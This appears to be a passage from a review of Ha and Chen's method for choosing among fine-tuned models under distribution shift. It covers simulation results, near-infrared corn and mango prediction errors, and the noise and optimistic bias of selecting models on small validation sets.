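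In simulations with 100 inputs, choosing the wrong method could greatly increase the error. When the shift was a hidden disturbance in five directions, the method designed for it had an excess error of 0.28, while a method designed for another shift had 54.6. The selection procedure, which was not given the type of shift, had an excess error of 0.43. In most of the other simulations, it did as well as the method designed for the shift.

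The benefits were smaller on real measurements. The table shows the mean squared error for predicting the moisture of corn or the dry matter of mangoes from the infrared light they reflect or absorb. The target is a new instrument in the first two rows and a new variety or stage of ripeness in the others.

| Task | Labels for fine-tuning | Labels for validation | Selected model | Target data alone |
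|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, first instrument | 24 | 12 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Corn, second instrument | 24 | 12 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Mango, first variety | 60 | 120 | 0.642 | 0.652 |
| Mango, second variety | 60 | 120 | 1.398 | 1.551 |
| Mango, hard to ripe | 60 | 120 | 1.505 | 2.062 |
| Mango, ripe to hard | 60 | 120 | 1.091 | 1.188 |

The selected model had the lower average error every time, though several of the differences are within the variation between random splits of the data. The comparison also somewhat favours the selected model, because the model trained on target data alone used only the labels in the fine-tuning column. For the mangoes, adding the validation labels would have tripled that model's training set. Ha and Chen also used the validation cases to tune each method's settings, so they based many decisions on 12 corn samples.

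Selection on so few cases is noisy. With 100 validation cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 5 percentage points if the true accuracy is 50%, and 4 if it is 80%. Comparing candidates on the same cases removes some of the noise, but often not enough. Suppose one candidate is right 84% of the time and another 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of cases. A practitioner would choose the worse candidate nearly one time in five with 100 validation cases, and about one time in three with 25. That mistake lowers accuracy by only four percentage points, and larger differences are easier to detect.

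The winning candidate's validation score will also tend to be too high. If nine candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best score among them on 100 cases will average about 86%. Real candidates make many of the same errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but an unbiased estimate of accuracy still requires cases that were not used in the selection.

Ha and Chen's candidates are all fine-tuned models. It would be sensible to add the unchanged source model, the source model with a fitted constant for each class, and a well-regularised model trained on the target alone. These take little work to produce, and one of them may be the best choice if none of the fine-tuned candidates suits the shift.
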